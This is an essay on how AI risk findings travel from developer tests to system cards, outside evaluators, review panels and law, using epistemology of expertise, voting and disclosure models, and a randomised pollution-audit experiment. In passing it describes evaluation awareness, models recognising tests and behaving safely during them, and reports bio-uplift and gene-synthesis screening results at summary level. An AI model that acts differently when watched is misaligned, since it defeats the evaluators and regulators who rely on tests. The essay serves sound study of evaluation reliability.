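# Institutions that produce reliable shared knowledge about AI risk

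## The bodies that assess AI risk and what reliable shared knowledge requires

AI risk assessment examines what harm an AI system could do and how well its safeguards would prevent it. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the larger models in Anthropic's Claude series. The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its developer can stop it from doing. Companies evaluate their own models before release. Since 2023, government institutes and non-profit groups have done so too, while other organisations write guidance for the tests or summarise the results. Ministers, company boards and members of the public act on these results, but hardly any of them can check whether they are correct.

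### Why outsiders rely on trust

Most frontier models run only on their developers' computers. Customers can put questions to a model but cannot inspect its training, try the versions that stayed inside the company, or see what other customers ask for. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download and examine them, but they lag behind closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on cyber tasks like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Real-world misuse is even harder to see from outside. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had published five case studies of research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said then that AI providers have a view of real use "that even governments and intergovernmental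 organizations lack", but it still could not tell whether the scientists involved meant any harm.

It also takes a specialist to judge whether a test result matters, such as a model recovering one administrator's password hash from a simulated network or scoring 0.59 on a set of virology questions.

Some results are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would help the next person design it. Publishing test questions is less dangerous, but they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists it as an open question whether releasing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) helps or limits later testing. Secrecy is therefore often justified, but it can also hide mistakes, and a reader who sees only what was published cannot tell whether an omission has a good reason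 or hides a mistake.

### Who produces the findings

Evaluation bodies test models or review a developer's own risk assessment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of a British government department with over 100 technical staff, does technical testing and research on safeguards. On 1 December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built to resist attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are close to useless without the many conditions AISI attached, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position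 than AISI had intended.

The American counterpart to Britain's AISI recently became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). METR and SecureBio are private evaluation bodies. METR works largely on what models can do autonomously, and SecureBio works on biology. The field is young. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) named six outside evaluators in a non-exhaustive list from September 2023, and worried about how few and how dependent these groups were.

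Standards organisations write agreed requirements for how others should test or manage AI. ISO and IEC do this internationally, CEN-CENELEC does it for Europe, and NIST publishes voluntary guidance in the United States. NIST announced one draft of such guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. There it conceded that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests are "only beginning to emerge". In November 2026 it released a further draft for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies must now use for AI under a presidential order of 29 September, as Space.com explained in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Evaluators have also started to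 write their own rules. SecureBio, for example, follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. None of these documents contains findings about a particular model.

Review panels are groups of appointed experts who judge and summarise evidence that other people produced. The best-known panel report is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. In the United States, President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

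These institutions overlap. CAISSI is part of NIST, and NIST's head is also CAISSI's acting director, so one person is currently responsible for both an American standard and the people who measure against it.

### One claim on its way from a test to a law

Suppose a developer's staff conclude that their new model "gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon". This hypothetical claim is blunt because a blunt claim is easier to follow than a hedged one. Anthropic, for one, could not make it about its best models today. It has explained that, from Claude Opus 4 onward, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic science education who tried to develop such weapons.

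Nobody can run the real experiment to measure an AI model's biological risk, so the developer chooses stand-in tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used only automated tests and ran no trials with human participants, reasoning that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was still stronger in this area. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, where experts had averaged 0.221. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long tasks about acquiring and designing a virus, both above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic treats as notable. For seven of ten pathogens, it designed DNA fragments that got past at least one method of screening gene-synthesis orders. Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins at all ten.

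How well such numbers indicate weapons risk depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A model may know a great deal of virology and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, described their group's work as moving beyond "does the model know biology" towards whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, calling one of its sequence-design tests a "necessary but insufficient" indicator. Even a plain accuracy score is ambiguous. It can measure how well a model does on the exact questions in the test or, as NIST points out, estimate how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

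A low score may also mean that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. AISI warned that better software around the model or a bigger budget could improve on its Zero Energy results. Or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. For a reassuring claim like the invented one, weak elicitation is the dangerous error because it makes the model look safer than it is. At this stage, only the developer's staff and any partner firm that wrote or graded a test can check.

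A trial with people tests the claim more directly. In 2025 a group called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks that modelled the recovery of a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. Overall success did not differ significantly between the groups, a result that a developer could cite in support of "no meaningful help". The natural check is replication, in which someone else independently repeats the test to see whether the same result appears. Repeating eight weeks of laboratory work is a large undertaking. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's records instead, which took less work.

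The original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants in the language-model group as choosing the right DNA fragments for one task. Only 12 of them finished it, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the obstacle. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested extra fragments along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 then used a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Part of the failure therefore came from the models' bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect that new trials could find more uplift, but nobody has tested this yet.

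The developer next writes its conclusion into a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. It usually judges the results against its safety framework, its written policy on which risks it measures and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Hedges are the first thing to be lost at this stage. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the model's uplift to would-be weapon makers "limited" and added its uncertainty in brackets, which a headline quoting the card is likely to drop. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in two successive documents.

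A card can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the developer may publish only some of its results, usually the favourable ones. This is called selective disclosure. For example, a developer could run ten tests and publish only the seven with reassuring results. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 5 (versions saved at different points in training) and says it reported the highest score on each test, which is the cautious choice when the test measures a dangerous ability. Readers can compare the card with earlier cards and look for contradictions, but they have to trust Anthropic about the scores it left out.

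It is also unclear whether the claim is about the bare model or the model behind its filters. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block dangerous biological exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic found the gap itself, which no outside reader could have done from the earlier documents. It had a model search the old exchanges, then manually reviewed the 62 flagged ones that did not come from its own staff or deliberate testing. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the review found no clearly worrying misuse, and the company raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

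An outside check comes next, if the developer allows one. Its worth depends on the evaluator's independence, meaning freedom from the developer's financial, operational and editorial control. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report using non-public material and did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". That section covered the automation of research, so it does not bear directly on the biological claim, but a reader of the public version alone could hardly have established such a disagreement. Outside checks are weakest on access. In September 2026 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, sees more but works on the developer's terms. Redaction, the removal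 of passages before publication at the developer's request, can then take out the detail on which the evaluator's judgement rested.

By the time the claim reaches a review panel, it is one line among hundreds. Panel members can confirm that the card and the outside report exist and that the summary matches them, but they cannot redo the judgement without the transcripts. They also have to generalise, so a claim about "this model, in this version, under these tests" becomes one about current models, and by publication the current models may be different ones. Even simple figures can vary between reports. Help Net Security gave GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy as 15.4 hours, while The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the model took just over five. Both could be right if the shorter figure was the fastest run, but someone who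 read only one article would not know that the figures differ.

Finally, Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments legally require frontier developers, including Anthropic and its competitors, to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Under such a law, an official could verify that a developer ran a test, hired an evaluator and filed a report. It is much harder to write a filing requirement that ensures the test is relevant to weapons, and filings tend to reduce a finding of "limited, with uncertainty" to a yes or a no.

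### Reliable, shared and in time

A finding is reliable when the procedure behind it tends to yield true findings, so a lucky guess is not reliable even if it is true. A finding is shared when parties with opposed interests accept it, including those it embarrasses. It is timely when it arrives before the decision is made and while the models it describes still matter.

Findings can be reliable without becoming shared knowledge. CAISI's tests may be sound, but the Associated Press reported that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone will soften the findings. A rival company or a foreign government has little reason to accept results it cannot read, however good they are.

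One camp took the novice trial as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier to making a weapon, and another attributed the result to weak models. Both relied on the same published data, which was partly wrong. It listed 56 correct fragment choices, but the notebooks support only 33.

Careful work struggles most with timeliness. A system card is timely because it comes out with the model, but the company selling the model writes it. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post. The test can no longer show what the newest models are unable to do, but evaluators can still use it to rank them by speed and cost (a median of $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra).

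### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether an institution delivers findings with these properties is itself an empirical matter, and the evidence on it is of mixed quality.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, including formal arguments about trust | The conditions under which a group's findings deserve belief | Whether any real institution meets them |
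| Experiments in other fields | Whether a change in procedure, such as who pays the auditor, causes more accurate reports | Whether the effect carries over to AI |
| Measurement studies of AI tests | Whether a score is repeatable and measures what its users claim | Whether anyone reports or uses the score honestly |
| Studies of published documents | What developers disclose, and what they leave out against a checklist | Whether the disclosed statements are true |
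| Case reports on evaluators | How access, deadlines and editing work in practice | How typical the case is |
| Expert panels and surveys | Where specialists agree, and how widely they differ | Whether the specialists are right |
| Standards and laws in use | What organisations do once a rule binds them | What they would have done without it |

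## Theory: when a group's findings deserve trust

Philosophers and economists have worked out conditions under which it is reasonable to believe what a group of experts reports. Their arguments show what follows if evaluators make their mistakes independently, or if readers know how many tests a developer ran. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether any real evaluation body meets those conditions, so the arguments are useful mainly for working out which facts about an institution to look for.

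### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked whether a person can rationally believe something without holding any evidence for it. In his example, A has done research and has evidence for a claim, while B has no such evidence but has good reasons to think that A does. Hardwig argued that B's belief in the claim is rational even if B could never do the research, could not judge its quality and might not understand it. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

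B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If a third person, C, has evidence against the claim, it should be weighed against A's evidence, not B's trust in A. A chain of people who trust one another therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence. The bioweapons claim in the earlier example passed along such a chain, from the developer's staff to a system card, a review panel and finally a minister. If the staff ran a poor test, everyone further along can behave sensibly and still pass on something false.

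Hardwig concluded that laypeople should usually not make up their own minds on matters for experts, though he expected many philosophers to dislike this view. Laypeople may raise some good objections, but only the experts can tell which ones are good. A layperson who asks other experts about the first one then has to rely on those experts too. If the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on a basis other than reason.

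He allowed one important exception. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These objections carry more weight from a layperson than from another expert, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. So an evaluator's independence matters most to the readers who are least able to check its work. A member of parliament has much more reason to care who paid for a test than a rival developer that can rerun it.

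Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined over two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things second-hand or the group knows something that no single member knows. An AI safety assessment can easily be like this, with separate teams for biology, cyber and autonomy, and a summary written by someone who has checked none of their work. The institution then needs a record of who vouches for which part, because the summary's author cannot vouch for all of it.

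### Choosing between experts

Hardwig said little about where B's good reasons come from. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) took up that question for a novice facing two experts with opposite views. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their past record.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot judge the premises. But the novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counted this as weak evidence of greater expertise, and warned that good coaching can produce the same impression. An institution can give outsiders this evidence only by having its disputes in public. For example, METR's disagreement with part of an Anthropic risk report is somewhat useful to a lay reader, and would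 be more useful alongside a reply from Anthropic and METR's answer to it.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. Novices can often check an expert's past answers eventually, even if only another expert could have judged them at the time. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. Many claims about catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way, because nobody may ever learn whether a model would have helped someone build a weapon. Narrower claims can be checked. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that new laboratory trials could find more uplift than the 2025 trial did, and if someone runs those trials, a layperson will be able to see whether they were right. An evaluation body that wants to earn trust through its track record has to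 publish predictions that outsiders can score later, and keep the wrong ones public.

The most useful part of Goldman's paper explains when several experts who agree should count for more than one. In his example, a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own support for a claim, because they believe whatever he believes. Suppose that expert X supports a claim, and that X's support is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Then Y supports it too. To update correctly, a novice has to multiply the four by a second ratio. This is the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree with X if it were false. If Y judges the claim independently and is as good an expert as X, the second ratio is also four, and the odds in favour of the claim rise sixteenfold in total. If Y copies X, the ratio is one and Y adds nothing. Y also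 adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right.

Y therefore needs some way to notice when X is wrong. Y might run a separate experiment, or look for flaws in X's reasons and be willing to point them out. By this reasoning, two institutes that run the same benchmark with the same software through the same public interface are not much better than one, and ten newspapers that summarise one system card count as one source.

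In *When experts disagree*, Coady agreed that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argued that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if Y looked hard at several experts before deciding to follow X, Y's choice is some evidence that X is a good expert. Likewise, a government that adopts AISI's findings after inspecting how AISI works adds evidence about AISI, but not about the model.

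A more pessimistic paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for giving up the search for a solution because the attempt will not reliably lead people to better justified judgements. Goldman called his own conclusion mixed. He was particularly worried about biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding. The other experts and the people who rate and train them may then all share the bias, which would make two of the novice's five kinds of evidence unreliable at once.

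### How a community can catch its own mistakes

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, built her theory around this kind of shared fault. She argued that data support a conclusion only in combination with background assumptions. A low score on a virology exam, for example, is evidence of low weapons risk only if a lack of the knowledge it tests holds would-be weapon makers back. People rarely state such assumptions, and those who share one are unlikely to notice it, so someone with a different point of view has to point it out.

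Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, gave four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus can count as knowledge. One is that it has recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions. NIST's comment periods on its draft guidance are an example, though they cover only the guidance and not findings about models. Another is that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. A comment period that never led to changes in the text would fail this condition, however many comments came in.

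Longino's third condition is a set of public standards, so that critics and those they criticise can appeal to the same aims. These standards oblige a body to answer relevant criticism and excuse it from answering the rest, but they must be open to criticism themselves. Her last condition is equality of intellectual authority. A consensus does not qualify if it results from political or economic power, or from the exclusion of dissenters. *How Values Can Be Good for Science* calls this equality "tempered" because Longino did not mean that everyone gets an equal say on everything regardless of training. Lee and Schunn explain that it is tempered according to intellectual capacity, education and other opportunities.

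Rolin (2021) points out that these demands apply to communities and institutions, not to individual scientists. An evaluation body with careful staff still fails to meet them if nobody outside can see its methods, or if the only people able to criticise those methods work for the developers it tests.

Wray's *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* defends her claim that social processes make inquiry possible and turn its results into more than opinion. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, found her account interesting but her pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". Pluralism here means that several accounts of one thing may all be correct even though nobody can combine them. This pluralism is awkward for anyone who has to decide whether to release an AI model. Longino accepted that some questions cannot stay open, such as how fast the materials in a nuclear waste store will degrade. She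 still thought it dangerous for an advisory panel to assume from the start that there is only one correct account, because the panel can then mistake a run of successful predictions for proof.

Hardwig tells outsiders to defer to experts, and Longino wants expert communities to let outsiders in. These views are mostly compatible, because Hardwig was advising an individual and Longino was describing the community to which the individual defers. A minister can reasonably defer to a community that meets Longino's conditions. But Hardwig and Longino still disagree about who may judge an objection. Hardwig thinks only experts can, while Longino would answer that experts who share an assumption are badly placed to judge an attack on it.

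Hardwig and Goldman treat an expert's interest as a reason to discount what the expert says. Longino thinks that people with different interests and values can be useful because they check each other, so she would rather include a developer, its rival and its critics than look for someone with no stake at all. Her conditions also require publicity, which is sometimes impossible when the subject is how to build a virus. A body that must keep its evidence secret can still meet Hardwig's standard by showing that its staff are competent and disinterested, but it can meet Longino's only in part, perhaps by letting security-cleared critics from rival institutions see the evidence. Criticism also takes time, and a model may be on sale for months before the critics have finished.

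### What a majority of evaluators is worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose that each member of a group is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, that all are equally accurate, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

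If five evaluators judge whether a model is dangerous, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 94% of the time. This is the probability that at least three of them are right. All five are right with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2, or 0.410, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2, or 0.205.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases something misleads all five evaluators at once, perhaps because the model recognised their tests and behaved safely during them. To keep each evaluator's overall accuracy at 80%, each must be right in eight-ninths of the remaining cases, since 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. In those cases the majority is right 98.8% of the time, which makes its overall accuracy 0.9 × 0.988, or 89%. Adding evaluators can raise the 98.8%, but they would be misled in the same 10% of cases, so the majority's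 overall accuracy can't exceed 90%.

| Number of evaluators | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Individual accuracy would not distinguish the two groups, because each evaluator is right 80% of the time in both. But five independent evaluators are all wrong in only about one in 3,000 cases, while five with the shared blind spot are all wrong in about one in ten. A unanimous verdict is therefore right 99.9% of the time in the independent group but 83% of the time in the other, only slightly better than a single evaluator's 80%.

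The group with the blind spot is more trustworthy when it splits four to one than when it is unanimous, because disagreement shows that the blind spot did not affect the verdicts. The majority is then right 99.8% of the time. Real blind spots are messier, and a dissenter appointed to disagree would not show that the blind spot was absent. Still, this result is a good reason to collect evaluators' verdicts separately before they confer, and to publish the splits.

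What the evaluators do differently also matters. If one of the five had better access and could tell that the model's behaviour was misleading, the other four would outvote it. Someone has to read the evaluators' reasons as well as count their verdicts, which is roughly what Longino asked for. The 10% in the example is invented, and nobody can calculate the true figure for AI evaluators from theory. Finding it would require measuring how often different evaluators go wrong on the same models.

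### One pass out of how many tries

How much selective disclosure misleads readers depends on how many results stay unpublished. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous. A safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. If each developer announces a single run in advance and then reports its result, 720 safe models and 60 dangerous ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 60 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or about 8%, down from 20% before the test.

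If each developer instead runs the test five times, perhaps with different settings, and publishes one pass if it gets any, a dangerous model fails all five runs with probability 0.7^5, or 0.168. So 166 of the 200 dangerous models will have a pass to show, as will practically all 800 safe ones. The chance that a model with a published pass is dangerous is now 166 in 966, or about 17%. It was 20% before any testing, so the reader has learned very little.

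The unpublished results would have greatly changed a reader's estimate. The chance of danger would be 99.5% if the reader knew that the other four runs were failures, and 0.1% if all five were passes. Both figures assume that the five runs are independent, which repeated runs on one model may well not be. Honest developers also get less credit than their results deserve. If half of developers announce one run, half announce the best of five, and readers cannot tell them apart, readers should put the chance of danger after a pass at 13%, even when the developer is honest.

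Announcing the test in advance solves the problem only if outsiders can confirm that there were no other runs. A developer can also err on the side of caution when selecting results, as Anthropic said it did with the checkpoints of Opus 5. This can make a model look worse than it is, but won't make it look safer as long as the list of checkpoints is complete.

### Why silence should be bad news, and often is not

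In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think selective disclosure might correct itself. Suppose five developers know their models' true safety scores, which are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can either prove its score or stay silent. If all stay silent, the public will assume the average, 50. The developers at 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The average of the silent ones is then 30, so the developer at 50 publishes. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer at 30 publishes too. Only the developer at 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and everyone can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. It suggests that readers should treat a missing result as the worst possible one.

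The argument holds only if readers know that the developer has a result. Suppose that half of developers, whatever their true score, never ran the test and so have nothing to publish. A silent developer may then be a good one that did no testing. Readers who reason correctly will estimate a silent developer's score at about 41, so developers with scores of 30 and 10 look better if they stay silent. A law that made every frontier developer run the test would take away this excuse, even if publication remained voluntary.

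Other assumptions can fail just as easily. Developers must be able to prove their scores, and one pass is not proof if the developer tried five times and didn't report the other tries. Publishing must have no downside for them, but a detailed result on pathogen design could help an attacker or a competitor, so a safe developer may have a good reason to withhold it. Readers must notice what is missing, which takes some knowledge of what a system card normally contains. They must also agree on what a good score is, but the same high cyber score could worry a regulator and attract a customer. In AI, most of these assumptions are doubtful at present, so a gap in a system card does not prove that the developer is hiding a bad result, though it would be wrong to ignore the gap.

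### How much evidence is enough

After one announced pass, the model in the example still has an 8% chance of being dangerous. The test result doesn't establish whether that is low enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this problem affects all of science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

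Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is k times as bad as holding back a safe one. Release is then the better choice only when the chance of danger is below 1/(1 + k). If k is 10, the limit is about 9%, and one announced pass is enough. If k is 100, the limit is just under 1%, and it takes three independent passes in a row, which lower the chance of danger to 8%, then 2.7%, then 0.9%. Two honest institutes with the same test and the same results can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they assign different values to k.

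Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2000 to decisions made long before a study reaches its conclusion. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. A pathologist who counts the doubtful cases is more likely to overstate the danger, and less likely to understate it, than one who leaves them out. An AI evaluator has to make the same kind of choice about a transcript in which a model gives partly correct instructions.

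An institution therefore cannot keep values out by telling its staff to set them aside. Fixing a threshold beforehand is often sensible, but whoever sets it has to make the value judgement then. Longino reached a similar view by arguing that values can enter through background assumptions, which cannot be removed mechanically. She suggested Rudner's paper as a starting point for advisory panels.

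Gregor Betz defended value-free science against this argument in a 2013 paper, answering that scientists can hedge. An evaluator can report that a model passed a given test under given conditions, or give a range for the risk, instead of declaring the model safe, and let elected politicians decide what to do. Rudner had foreseen a version of this reply and objected that a statement of probability is one more hypothesis that someone has to accept. Betz thought scientists could hedge until nobody could reasonably doubt the statement, so that the remaining chance of error was no more worrying than for ordinary facts everyone takes for granted.

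Betz's reply works quite well for the final sentence of a report, though a headline writer who drops a hedge from that sentence makes the value judgement without noticing. The reply is also a good argument for leaving k to ministers. It works less well for the rat livers. An evaluator who hedged every doubtful transcript might end up with a range too wide for any minister to use. A reasonable compromise is to publish the count both with and without the doubtful cases.

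### Honest researchers and a biased field

Hardwig and Goldman both advised laypeople to look at experts' interests. Goldman cited a study of cancer drugs in which company-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions far less often than reports with non-profit sponsors. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher's judgement, if researchers use different methods and the system rewards merit.

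An example much simpler than their model shows how. Half of the researchers in a field use method A, which tends to make a product look safe, and half use method B, which does not. All of them believe in their method and report exactly what they find. A company funds only those who use A, and the extra money lets each of them publish three papers for every one published by a user of B. Method A now accounts for 75% of the papers. If newcomers adopt the two methods in proportion to the papers they read, 75% of the next generation will use A and will produce 90% of the papers. In the generation after that, the figure is 96%, even though an investigation of every researcher would find no misconduct.

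Holman and Bruner warned that trying to fix this problem with independent funding makes it worse unless there are further restrictions. In the illustration, this could happen if a public funder awarded grants by publication record, as a fair-minded funder might, because most of its money would then go to users of A.

Access to models could influence AI evaluation in the way that money influences medicine. A developer might invite the evaluators whose methods usually produce reassuring results. Those evaluators would gain experience, publish more and train the next group, while others became less familiar with the newest models. Neither disclosing payments nor auditing any single evaluator would reveal this. Having someone other than the developer choose the evaluators would help, as would choosing them partly for the variety of their methods. Finding out whether developers select evaluators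 this way would require knowing which ones they turned down as well as which they invited.

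## Experiments on auditing, registration and sponsorship in other fields

Theory can explain why a paid assessor might distort a report, but not how often this happens or whether different rules would prevent it. Researchers in other fields have measured both. The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in western India. Evidence from heart trials, psychology and drug research is weaker, but it covers procedures that the experiment did not test.

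### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm can't stay with the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

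In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. For $480, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

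The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They put 233 plants under the new system at random and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
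- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independently measured pollution in both groups.

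Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, and they placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. Most of the readings in that band were false, since the backchecks found only 19% of plants there and 59% above the limit. The auditors' reports alone could not have shown this, because plants might also cluster just below the limit if they saved money by cleaning their emissions only enough to pass.

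The pattern was similar across all pollutants. The table shows the share of readings at or below the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| System | Auditors' reports | Backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system thus reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. For suspended particles, auditors under the new system still reported that 39% of plants were just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14% in that range.

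The new system seems to have affected reporting more by changing the terms of the job than by attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of them in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the backchecks pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

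Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters.

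This fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or had their power cut off in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports apparently changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Which of the four changes worked

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately and every plant under the new system got all of them. There are clues about two of the changes, though neither clue comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because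 they realised that someone might check those audits too.

Duflo and colleagues thought the parts depended on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. With checks alone, the auditor would still want to please the client who decides whether to hire them again. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for measurements. An institution that adopts only a central fund for paying auditors therefore can't infer from this experiment that false reports will fall by 80%.

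The authors also warned that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that the effect might fade after two years if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

### Registering a study before its results are known

Checking an auditor's reading does not help if researchers can decide afterwards which reading counts. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly state what they will measure, and which outcome is the main one, before they know the results.

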